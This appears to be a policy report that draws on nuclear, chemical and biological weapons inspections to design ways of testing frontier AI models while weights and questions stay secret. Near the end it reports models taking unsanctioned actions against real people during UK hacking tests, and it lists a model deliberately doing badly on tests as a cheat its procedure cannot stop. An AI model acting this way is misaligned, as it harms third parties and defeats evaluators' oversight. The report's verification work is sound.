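Plutonium emits gamma rays, some of which pass through a warhead's casing and container. The rays' energies differ between isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different atomic weights. A detector outside the container can therefore show that plutonium is present and estimate how much of it is plutonium-239, the isotope that weapons designers want.

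The same readings can reveal too much. *Arms Control Verification*, a summary of research at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, warns that measurements could give away a component's size, shape or characteristic mass. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) reports that British scientists found someone might be able to work out design information from raw radiation data. Nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have also promised not to help other states acquire weapons, so they are not allowed to show inspectors everything, even if they want to.

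An information barrier is equipment that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed answer. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes one that the two countries built. A germanium detector picks up gamma rays from the closed container and passes the readings to a sealed electronic unit. A program in the unit compares the energies of the gamma rays with those of the material the owner has declared. A green light comes on if enough of the material is present, and a red one if not. The unit then deletes the readings.

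A green light gives inspectors weaker evidence than seeing inside the warhead would. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* argues that inspectors have to accept some uncertainty, because opening a weapon may be the only way to prove it is genuine.

### Attributes and templates

The program needs something to compare the readings with. Under the attribute approach, the two sides agree on a few properties that aren't secret, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and the device checks for each. Under the template approach, the device records a detailed fingerprint of the object and compares it with the fingerprint of a warhead both sides accept as genuine.

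Attribute checks are easier to agree on because the parties need no secret reference object, but they are also easier to cheat. If the agreed minimum is two kilograms of plutonium and a warhead holds four, the owner could remove almost half the plutonium and still pass. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that an owner who knows the thresholds knows exactly what it can remove without being detected.

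A template would reveal the missing plutonium and could also distinguish one type of warhead from another. But the inspector needs evidence that the template is genuine. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues suggest letting the inspector choose a warhead from an active missile or bomber. A state that wanted its deterrent to work would be unlikely to deploy fakes.

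### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tried the attribute approach. From 1996 they looked for a way to place plutonium and uranium from surplus weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring, so that neither country could put the material back into warheads. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) says that converting the material into forms that revealed nothing secret would have taken decades. Inspectors therefore needed a way to check it while its shape and composition were still secret.

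Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, recalls that the three parties considered four levels of ambition:

1. accept only material that no longer held secrets
2. accept secret material without trying to prove that it came from a warhead
3. confirm that each item was a warhead or a particular part of one
4. follow warheads from the moment they left their missiles

They chose the second level because the first would have added little to existing arrangements, and the third and fourth carried greater security risks. This made the task manageable, but a green light would have shown only that a container held weapons-grade plutonium.

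The parties reviewed every measurement method they could find and concluded that each might reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They settled on a barrier that would check three attributes:

- the container holds plutonium
- it has at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240
- the plutonium's mass exceeds a minimum agreed for the site

A gamma-ray detector would identify the isotopes. A second instrument would count neutrons that arrive in groups, and the two sets of readings together would give the mass. A watchdog circuit would switch the system off if anyone opened it.

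By November 2001 the two countries were close to a model agreement and had largely settled how inspections would begin at one storage site in each country. The final report in 2002 found no technical problem that would prevent inspections. That finding was somewhat generous, since Shea had written a year earlier that checking the equipment for tampering was still the agency's hardest task. The parties also never settled what should happen if an item failed, and they had done no specific work on measuring uranium.

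The project still ended for political reasons. The United States wanted to submit whole plutonium cores, while Russia wanted to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement but did not get it. A separate deal in 2000, under which each country would dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, drew political attention away from the project. Shea, who had run the IAEA's side of the work, wrote that the new Bush and Putin administrations then chose to "call it a success, and walk away". Scientists carried on and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. Rockwood and Shea (2015), in *Nuclear Disarmament*, argued that the draft agreement could still serve as the basis for a new one.

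### Britain and Norway rehearse an inspection

In 2007 Britain and Norway began working on how a country without nuclear weapons, such as Norway, could help verify the disarmament of a country that has them, such as Britain. To protect British secrets, they swapped roles in an exercise. Norwegians played the hosts, from the fictional country of "Torland", who were dismantling an "Odin" bomb, and British staff played the inspectors, from the equally fictional "Luvania". The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

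The two teams negotiated the rules during a visit in December 2008. The inspectors asked to measure the bomb outside its container, arguing that this would prove the reading came from the bomb itself. The hosts suspected a ploy and refused. The inspectors later admitted that they had partly wanted more time to study the bomb's shape.

At the main inspection in June 2009, the hosts took the bomb apart out of the inspectors' sight. The inspectors worked under managed access, a set of rules that protects the host's unrelated secrets. They swept the rooms with radiation monitors beforehand, and during the work they checked everyone and everything going in or out, except the sealed containers declared to hold the bomb or its core. They sealed containers and doors with glitter set in glue, whose random pattern would be very hard to copy, and compared photographs of each seal to see whether anyone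 had disturbed it. They used the information barrier four times, and it showed a green light each time.

Seals peeled off painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal. The hosts had agreed to take all the measurements themselves, but they had too few staff, and the inspectors sometimes worked unsupervised. Both teams were still highly confident at the end that they had met their obligations.

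The inspectors could say that the same object had passed through the whole process, but not that it had been an Odin bomb at the start, because a green light showed only that the container held the right kind of radioactive material. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialization problem" and left it unsolved.

The hosts in 2009 had also been unusually helpful, and the exercise included no cheating. In December 2010 the teams tried a harder version at a British weapons site, where the British hosts were under orders to put security first and to answer requests without volunteering anything. The Norwegian inspectors left without a clear picture of the building or a workable plan for using the detector, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). Much of the confidence in 2009 probably came from the hosts' goodwill. The paper concludes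 that an inspection system must produce high confidence however little the parties trust each other, which the 2010 exercise did not do.

The device improved. In 2012 the two countries tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, and it could eventually confirm in a laboratory that a sample was weapons-grade. They still called it a research tool. It could not identify a warhead, and there was no treaty under which to use it. The United States and Britain held a similar exercise in 2010 and 2011 to see how two nuclear-armed countries could check each other (Hauck and Russell, 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*).

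### Who supplies the equipment

The host has to be sure that the box leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that its light reflects a real measurement. Whoever supplies the box has an advantage, because an inspector could hide a recorder in it and a host could program it to show a green light for any object.

Hosts usually insist on supplying the measuring equipment. The Trilateral Initiative would have required each device to come from the country where inspectors would use it. The host would probably also store the equipment between visits and have plenty of time to alter it. In an American exercise in 1967, the side playing the cheat altered measuring equipment to give false readings, and the detection rate was only 4%. Cliff and colleagues note that a cheat who tried this 20 times would still face a 56% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.96²⁰). That figure assumes each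 attempt has an independent chance of detection, but inspectors who miss an altered device once may keep missing it on every visit.

Engineers have tried several ways to satisfy both sides:

| Method | What it offers | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Joint design from simple, commercial parts | Both sides know what should be inside | Either could alter a finished unit |
| Test samples that should pass or fail | Exposes a device that always shows green | A hidden switch could turn the cheating on later |
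| Software written in two programming languages | Shows which version is easier to check | Doesn't protect the detector |
| Random choice between identical units | The host can't know which unit the inspector will use | The inspector must be able to recognise tampering |

Random choice is the most promising of these. Suppose the host delivers ten identical units, and the inspector picks one to use and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one unit, the inspector has only a one-in-ten chance of using it and will otherwise take it apart. If the host has rigged all ten, the inspector will dismantle nine rigged units. The Trilateral parties preferred a version in which the IAEA would examine a sample and keep the remaining units under seal. If the IAEA had built the equipment instead, each government's review might have taken 18 months.

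Inspectors can't take home the unit they used, because it may still hold secrets. In the British–Norwegian design, they could re-examine every part after use except the one that had processed the data. But that design did not address the link between the detector and the barrier. The detector registers everything, so someone could copy or change its signal before the barrier filters it. The Trilateral parties planned to put the detectors inside an enclosure that blocked signals in both directions.

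### Comparing warheads without recording a secret

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed checking warheads without ever recording their secret design. The method is based on the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Glaser and colleagues explained the principle with marbles. A host has two small bags and wants to prove that they hold equal numbers of marbles without revealing the number. The host prepares ten pairs of buckets, picking a large random number for each pair and putting that many marbles in both buckets. The inspector chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the two buckets in each pair match. The host then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and the inspector counts those too. If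 both buckets now hold 4,200 marbles, the bags held the same number, but the inspector can't tell whether that was 30 or 50.

In the warhead test, bubbles take the place of the marbles. A machine fires neutrons through the object at a set of detectors. Each detector is a small container of droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Dense parts of the object block more neutrons, so the bubble counts form a picture of the inside. To hide this picture, the host secretly preloads the detectors with bubbles that form its negative.

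Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 1,000 bubbles per detector, the number that would form with nothing in the way. At one position, a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to form 400 bubbles, so the host loads that detector with 600 before the test. Afterward it holds about 1,000, as does every other detector. The counts vary by chance, typically by about √1,000, or 32, but this variation reveals nothing about the warhead. If a fake lets through enough neutrons to form 550 bubbles at the same position, the total is 1,150, which is too far from 1,000 to be chance.

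A cheating host could prepare a negative of the fake, so the inspector randomly assigns the sets of loaded detectors to the objects. With one reference warhead and one fake, the host has an even chance that each negative is matched with its own object. The chance of five such matches in a row is one in 32, and Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95%.

Philippe and colleagues worked out the general case, with n objects and a probability β that a mismatch passes unnoticed. A host who cheats as effectively as possible escapes with a probability of at most

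1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

The first term is the chance that every negative is paired with its own object, and the second is the chance that at least one is mismatched but the test doesn't detect it. With ten objects and β at 0.1, the sum is 0.19. Running the test three times, with a new random choice each time, would reduce it to below 0.01.

The detectors also contain no electronics for either side to tamper with. A host who presents a fake reveals information, because the mismatch leaves a pattern in the bubbles, and this may discourage cheating. But an honest host who loads the wrong negative would reveal information too.

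Philippe and colleagues also carried out the first experiment, with two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a metal hood in place of a warhead. They tested one arrangement identical to the reference and four altered ones, using seven detectors with about 1,200 bubbles in each. The matching arrangement passed without revealing its pattern, and the method could detect arrangements that differed significantly. This showed that the principle works on real objects, but the experiment was far from a real inspection because the team measured from only one direction and used no nuclear material.

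Other groups have worked on the parts that this test left out. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a method that checks isotopes as well as shape, again without relying on electronics to protect the data. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) moved an isotope check from theory to the laboratory. In *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), simulations with slower neutrons gave good results on a hollow sphere, but the paper called for more work on small differences between objects of the same type. Such differences are a problem for any template, because a strict test may reject a genuine warhead and expose some of its detail, while a loose one makes cheating possible.

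All of these methods need a genuine reference warhead. If the host supplies a fake reference and matching fakes, the fakes will pass every test.

### What carries over to AI models

An information barrier for AI would be a sealed computer that runs a test on a secret model and reports only the score, or whether the score exceeds a limit. The company would worry that the machine could copy the model's weights, and the foreign testers would worry that it might report a false score. Designing the machine jointly and choosing one at random from a set of identical machines could reassure both sides.

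Testers would also have an initialization problem, since a company could submit a weaker model in place of its best one. They might choose a model from the servers its customers use, much as a nuclear inspector might choose a warhead from an active missile, but that would not help with a model the company has never released.

Showing the result as a single light suits warhead checks better than AI tests. In an AI test, it would hide the transcripts, which testers need to find mistakes in their own software, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes learned from their 2024 maths test.

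Warheads and AI models differ mainly in how easily a spy could use what leaked. A spy with a perfect picture of a warhead would still need plutonium, factories and probably years of work to build one, while someone who copies a model's weights has the model itself and can use it the same day, given enough chips.

A model's weights, however, are much harder to smuggle out through a yes-or-no answer. A warhead's secrets include a few short numbers, such as the mass of its plutonium, which a handful of signals could reveal. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up eight trillion bits, and a light that conveyed one bit per second would need about 250,000 years to transmit them. The network cables, disk drives and technicians around the machine would be a far greater danger, because a single failure there could permanently give a rival a working copy.

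## Chemical inspections that were agreed and biological ones that were not

Governments own nuclear warheads and keep them at a small number of guarded sites. Private companies hold most of the world's industrial chemicals and microbes, as well as most AI models, and use them mainly for peaceful work. An inspector looking for weapons at such a company will usually find none but may see many trade secrets.

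Governments accepted this risk for chemistry. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, took effect in April 1997 and has 193 members. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Governments negotiated weaker rules for biology for six years, until the United States rejected the text in July 2001. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, still has no inspectors.

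### What chemical companies declare

The chemical treaty bans any toxic chemical held to kill or harm people. Its routine checks rely on three lists, or schedules, which OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) describes. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 covers those with some legitimate uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas that factories now use to make plastics.

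Companies report to their own government, which sends the OPCW a national declaration every year. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year must declare it, and inspectors can visit a site that makes more than 200. Owners must also declare many plants that handle no listed chemical, because some of them could switch to making one. Inspectors give two days' notice for a Schedule 2 site and five for a Schedule 3 site or one that handles no listed chemical. They check that the plant matches its declaration and look for signs of undeclared chemicals, especially those on Schedule 1.

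By the end of August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries. It planned 200 for that year, down from its normal 241, with 130 of the 200 at unlisted plants. States submit their declarations fairly reliably. OPCW (2026) lists 66 states that reported their 2025 activities by the 31 March 2026 deadline, plus six that had nothing to report.

Funding is a bigger problem. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the agency was missing a quarter of its annual €83 million budget in November, largely because the United States had not paid its full share. The agency's head told staff that operational activities would pause in December. An AI testing body that relied on US funding would face the same risk, even if the United States never voted against its work.

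### Rehearsals at working plants

Chemical companies feared that inspectors would learn their recipes, their customers and how much they produced. Diplomats in Geneva could not settle by argument whether an inspection would reveal these things, so many governments held national trial inspections at working chemical plants in the second half of the 1980s and the early 1990s. Their own officials played the international inspectors. The United States held its first trial in February 1989, at an Akzo Chemicals plant in West Virginia. Britain also rehearsed surprise inspections at its secret military sites.

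The trials showed that inspectors could often confirm what a plant was making without studying the details of the process. They also showed that company records, samples, and arguments on arrival about what the team was allowed to see would cause trouble. The treaty therefore provides for a written agreement on how inspectors will work at each Schedule 2 site, so that many of those arguments can be settled in advance.

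The rehearsals also let companies help design the rules they would have to follow. American and Chinese AI companies have no such role in the dialogue between their governments, but a national trial would not require one. The US government could have CAISI staff play a Chinese inspection team at an American AI company, and the Chinese government could have its own staff play an American team at a Chinese company. Neither country would have to admit foreign inspectors.

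### Managed access

Britain's rehearsals did much to shape managed access, which the British and Norwegian teams later used in their mock warhead inspection. For a challenge inspection, which one state requests because it suspects another, the treaty lets the host:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment or displays
- log off computers
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or their breakdown products, are present
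- ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain places

A host that uses these powers must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is hiding nothing forbidden. The limit on samples works like the information barrier for warheads, since inspectors learn whether a nerve agent is there but not what else the company makes. Random selection can miss a violation. If a host has hidden a weapons workshop in one of ten similar buildings and inspectors may enter three chosen at random, they have a 30% chance of finding it.

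In 1984 the United States had proposed a far bolder scheme, with short-notice inspections of suspect government sites and no right of refusal. By 1991 it was asking for more protection for its own secret sites. When the Senate approved the treaty in 1997, it added a condition that no sample collected in the United States could go to a foreign laboratory. A 1998 law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. A government that won't let chemical samples leave the country is unlikely to let a model's weights leave, so foreign testers would almost certainly have to work in the United States or connect remotely to American servers.

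### The challenge inspection nobody has requested

Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection, and it must do so within 12 hours. The host must let the team inside the disputed site within 108 hours of its arrival in the country, but may use managed access once the team is inside.

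No state has ever used this power. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no state had requested an inspection of this kind since 1997, and the agency's public documents from 2026 mention no requests. The agency still trains for challenge inspections, but many members have not done their part to prepare. In May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW where a team should enter the country, and 20 had sent no usable information about visas for inspectors.

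Syria offered the clearest occasion for a challenge inspection. It joined the treaty in 2013, and by January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything it had declared, but Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons. No government requested a challenge inspection, even after an attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people in April 2018. Greengarden (2020) examined the case for a request in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* and called it "uncharted territory".

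States have preferred less formal steps, asking the OPCW for special missions in Syria and for technical help in countries such as Britain, Germany and Ukraine. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died of the toxin epibatidine. In March they asked Russia for clarification under the treaty article that also provides for challenge inspections. Russia answered eight days later, and the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows France still pursuing the matter in May.

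Requesting a challenge inspection is in effect a public accusation. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish, the accused looks innocent, and the next accusation is harder to make. The accused may also demand an inspection in return. These risks probably explain much of states' reluctance to request inspections. The right to do so may still deter some cheating, though nobody can measure how much. A right to demand a test of a rival's AI model might go unused for the same reasons.

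In March 2026, the OPCW's director-general told members that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative" on allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). Evidence can be lost even when the host government cooperates. In August 2025, former Syrian weapons experts told the agency about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The agency advised Syria's new government to leave them in place, but poor security delayed the inspection. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had moved them a month earlier and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard.

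### How laboratories prove they can be trusted

Inspectors who suspect a banned chemical can send samples away for analysis. The OPCW sends each sample to at least two designated laboratories, so no country's chemists can decide the result alone. In March 2026 it had 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples, in 24 countries (OPCW, 2026).

A laboratory earns and keeps this status through proficiency tests on samples whose contents it doesn't know. For the 56th test, in 2024–25, Britain's defence laboratory Dstl helped design and prepare the samples. Dstl's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* describes months of quality checks to make them resemble evidence from a suspected release. A second laboratory marked the answers. OPCW (2025) reports 27 participating laboratories, including those two. One of the other 25 dropped out, so 24 took the test.

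Each laboratory receives six samples and has 15 days to analyse them and report. The material varies from test to test, and half the samples in the 48th were hand sanitiser, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. One or two of the planted chemicals are often missing from the reference databases, so chemists have to work out what they are. After the 56th test, the laboratories discussed the draft marks at a meeting in February 2025 and had two weeks to comment before the results became final.

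To get an A, a laboratory must identify every planted chemical and supply enough data to prove it. According to a slide presentation by Atas from a Turkish government conference, a laboratory gets an F if it finds no planted chemical, hands in its report late, or reports a chemical that isn't there. The last rule is severe because a false positive in a real case could lead to a country being accused of a war crime.

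To keep its designation, a laboratory must normally take a test every year and have at least two As and a B from its three most recent ones. Suppose a laboratory earns an A 90% of the time and a B otherwise. Its chance of meeting the standard over three tests is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

or about 97%. A laboratory that earns an A only half the time would meet it only half the time. If a laboratory falls short, the OPCW suspends it or withdraws its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples. Good laboratories do slip. In the 51st test, in 2022, ten found every chemical, while another failed to report in time, according to OPCW (2022).

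AI institutes have no equivalent entry test. A government joins the International Network because it has an institute, whether or not that institute can get the same score as the others. An entry test for AI could use models with planted skills, much like the trial suggested by the Soviet offer of 1987. In chemical testing, real samples reach a laboratory in three unlabelled containers, one with the suspect material, one with a control and one with a blank, according to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, a paper on an American trial of more realistic tests. AI testers could receive three unlabelled models, only one of which had the planted skill. An institute that reported the skill in all three would fail, which would discourage testers from reporting dangers that aren't there.

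Passing such a test would show that an institute was competent, but not that its verdict on a real frontier model was right, because nobody knows everything a frontier model can do.

### The biological protocol of 1995–2001

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins except in types and quantities that peaceful purposes justify. Nobody can inspect a member to check compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme for years after joining. In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol to add checks. Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat, led the negotiations and issued a complete compromise text in March 2001.

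The text had three main parts. States would declare their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other sites. A new organisation would send small teams on short visits to randomly chosen declared sites, where the host would decide how much they saw. It would also investigate suspicious outbreaks and facilities. These rules were weaker than the chemical ones. A team could generally enter a suspect facility only if the new organisation's council voted in favour, whereas a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty goes ahead unless a large majority of that treaty's council votes against it.

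On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text and that no redrafting would make it acceptable. He gave three main reasons.

The first objection was commercial secrecy. A drug company's most valuable possession may be a single strain of microbe, and a visitor who carried off a few cells could grow more. American drug companies had opposed routine visits throughout the talks. Supporters of the protocol replied that the host would control access, that trial visits in several countries had protected company secrets, and that government inspectors already examined drug factories for safety. They could also point to four years of chemical inspections. This was a good reply, but a visitor who sees only what the host chooses to show is less likely to catch a cheat.

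The second reason was biodefence. Scientists prepare for an attack by studying which germs an enemy might use and which defences would fail, and a list of their laboratories could guide an attacker. Supporters answered that the declarations needed only general information, and that secret work on germs makes other countries suspicious. Both arguments grew stronger in September 2001, when the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small plant able to produce germs. The government called the work defensive, but Washington would probably have suspected a violation if another country had done the same.

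The United States also argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. A weapons programme needs little space, it uses the same equipment as a vaccine maker, and its operators can sterilise everything before a visit. The secret plant supports this argument, since the Pentagon had built it from ordinary commercial parts to see whether anyone would notice. Supporters thought visits would make cheating riskier and give governments a way to follow up intelligence, though they didn't claim that visits would find every hidden laboratory.

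The American case was strongest on detection, but Washington overstated what it proved. A government worried that the protocol was too weak to catch cheats could have asked for stronger inspections, yet the United States had spent much of the negotiation asking for weaker ones. Concern for its own secrets fits that record better than concern about other countries' weapons. Most other governments, including close allies, had been willing to continue from Tóth's text, but the group worked by consensus, so the talks stopped.

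### The biological talks in 2026

In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification among its seven topics. It too decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, records broad support for the draft and names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had objected in recent sessions. The United States has also disputed parts of the text.

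The members agree that a conference in 2027 should create another group, open to all of them, to work on compliance and verification, but they have argued over what it may discuss. The draft refers to "possible legally-binding measures", as the 2022 text did. Some delegations in effect object to the word "possible", because they hold that only binding verification works, while others want to explore voluntary measures too. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in February the United States proposed confining the discussion to the treaty's first two articles, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many delegations wanted a wider scope.

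By the end of August, delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5% of the draft, including nearly all the points on verification. None of it is final until they accept the whole draft. The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding", as quoted in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Agreement would create a group to discuss verification, 26 years after governments had a finished text to consider.

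Members do exchange information about their laboratories and biodefence work, but nobody checks it. In 2025 at least 117 of nearly 190 members submitted a report, a record for the sixth year in a row, according to CBW Events (2025).

### Which treaty AI testing resembles

Both industries had trade secrets and worked with materials that have peaceful uses, so neither fact explains why only the chemical treaty has inspectors. The table lists the differences that probably mattered more and shows where frontier AI stands on each.

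| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | Tonnes of listed chemicals | Very little, because germs multiply | Chips and computing power, but not abilities |
| What a thief could carry off | Details of a process | A living sample that grows | Weights that copy perfectly |
| Sites to watch | Thousands of plants | Thousands of laboratories | A few leading developers |
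| The US government's own secrets | Few, since it was giving up its weapons | Active biodefence research | Active military and intelligence work |
| Industry | Helped design the inspections | US drug companies opposed routine visits | Tests with its own government, by choice |
| Rehearsals | Many, at working plants | Some trial visits | Mostly on released models |

The US government's desire to protect its own secrets seems to have mattered most. Chemical companies had worries much like those of drug companies, and managed access largely met them. But by 1990 the United States had agreed with the Soviet Union to destroy most of its chemical weapons, so inspectors threatened little that it wanted to keep. It did, however, have biological research that it meant to continue in secret. AI is closer to the biological case, because American agencies use the newest models for defence and intelligence,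 and the government has classified its main cyber test. The Chinese government is unlikely to be any more open.

AI also resembles biology in what a thief could take and, to a large extent, in what inspectors can measure. But AI has few developers, which gives inspectors an advantage they lack in chemistry and biology. A body that could visit only ten companies would reach most of the models that matter today, though not the copies of open-weight models that anyone can retrain.

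Industry's attitude is the difference governments could most easily change. The chemical treaty forbids members from trading Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. American manufacturers estimated that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports, and they lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, including its inspections. AI companies face no such loss if their governments refuse shared testing. The countries behind the September call could change that by making independent testing a condition of sale, but few of them could easily do without American models.

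## Ways to test a model while its weights and the test questions stay secret

AI developers worry about keeping a model's weights secret, much as drug companies worried about keeping their microbes secret. Testers also need to keep their test questions secret.

Test questions often leak into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. Questions about weapons can also reveal what a government knows. If a test asks how to get past a particular obstacle in making a pathogen, anyone who reads it learns that the testers consider that obstacle important.

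To test a closed model, either the developer has had to trust the tester with its weights or the tester has had to trust the developer with its questions. Testers have usually sent in their questions and relied on contracts and on the developer's promise not to keep a record. Trask and colleagues know of no outside tester that has received a frontier model's weights in order to keep its questions secret.

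### Four places to run the test

The testers could visit the developer and run their questions on its computers, under rules like those for managed access in chemical weapons inspections. The weights would stay where they are, and the developer could search the testers and watch their screens. But the developer's machines could record the questions, and the testers would have to trust the developer to give them the right model.

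Remote questioning is cheaper and has the same two weaknesses. It also gives the testers a large number of answers, which someone could use to train another model (distillation). The logs of a large hacking test could run to billions of tokens, and much of that text would be step-by-step records of a frontier model breaking into networks. The developer could limit the number of attempts or hide the model's reasoning, but either would make the test worse.

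A secure enclave, which hides its contents from the machine's operator, could hold both the model and the questions. Neither side would have to show its secret to the other, though both would have to trust the chip and the software.

The fourth option is a neutral facility. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The testers supply and run the computers in an inner room. The developer's side controls an outer room, where it blocks cables and radio signals, searches people on their way out and lets through only an agreed amount of information. A third country could host the building. Baker and colleagues accept that someone might bribe a guard, but note that developers already run this risk in their own data centres. They do, but the shared facility would also have a rival government's engineers working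 in the inner room.

| Arrangement | What the developer must trust | What the testers must trust | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | The visitors, after a search | The developer's machines and choice of model | Questions, and what visitors remember |
| Remote questioning | The testers not to train on the answers | The developer not to keep the questions or switch models | Questions, and answers in bulk |
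| Secure enclave | The chip maker and the agreed software | The chip maker and the agreed software | Weights or questions, if either has a flaw |
| Neutral facility | Its own guards in the outer room | Their own computers in the inner room | Weights, if someone smuggles out a drive |

The host also has to contain the model. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during UK AISI's hacking tests. On 1 October 2026 UK AISI described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. A sealed room without an internet connection would reduce this danger, so a neutral facility might contain a model more safely than an ordinary laboratory.

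### How an enclave keeps both secrets

The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it, so the company that runs the data centre sees only scrambled data.

The chip also signs a fingerprint, or hash, of the software in the enclave, which is a short string of characters calculated from a file by a standard formula. The developer and the testers each compare this fingerprint with that of the software they agreed to use. If the two match, the developer sends in the encrypted weights and the testers send in the encrypted questions. According to Trask and colleagues, if the software itself is sound, the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break these protections.

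That condition is a problem because the code that runs a frontier model is often secret too. Testers can't approve code without reading it, since a hidden line might copy their questions to the developer. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, while the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

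### A worked example with a fingerprint of the weights

Suppose two governments have agreed that a model needs extra safeguards if it solves 65% or more of 1,000 secret hacking tasks. A company wants to show that its new model, with a trillion weights, is below the limit. It could use a procedure like the one that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed at the University of Cambridge:

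1. The company publishes a fingerprint of the weights. With the common formula SHA-256 it is 256 bits long, however large the model. Changing a single weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from it to the weights.
2. The testers publish a fingerprint of their questions and marking program.
3. Both sides check the enclave's software and send in their secrets.
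4. The enclave calculates both fingerprints again from what it has received, runs the test and signs a statement that this model scored 57% on this test.
5. The enclave shuts down and its memory is lost.
6. After the release, the company's servers also run the model in enclaves, which sign the fingerprint of whatever they load. Customers or inspectors compare it with the published one.

With 1,000 tasks, a score of 57% has a 95% confidence interval of about 54–60%, so the model is clearly under the limit. The result can take only 1,001 values (0 to 1,000 tasks solved), so it carries less than ten bits of information, compared with about eight trillion bits for the weights.

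| Cheat | Does the procedure stop it? |
|---|---|
| The company submits a weaker model for testing | Yes, because the released model won't match |
| The company retrains the model after the test | Yes, even if it changes one weight |
| Either side reports a false score | Yes, because it lacks the enclave's signature |
| The testers later claim to have used other questions | Yes, because the questions won't match |
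| The company runs a different model on some servers | Only if someone checks those servers |
| The company adds better tools or a larger token budget | No, because the weights are the same |
| The model deliberately does badly on tests | No |
| The company keeps a stronger model and never declares it | No |

Random checks could detect whether a company is running a different model on some of its servers. If it did so on 5% of them, 60 checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Running a public service in enclaves is feasible, since WhatsApp already does so for some AI features. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for designing such a service.

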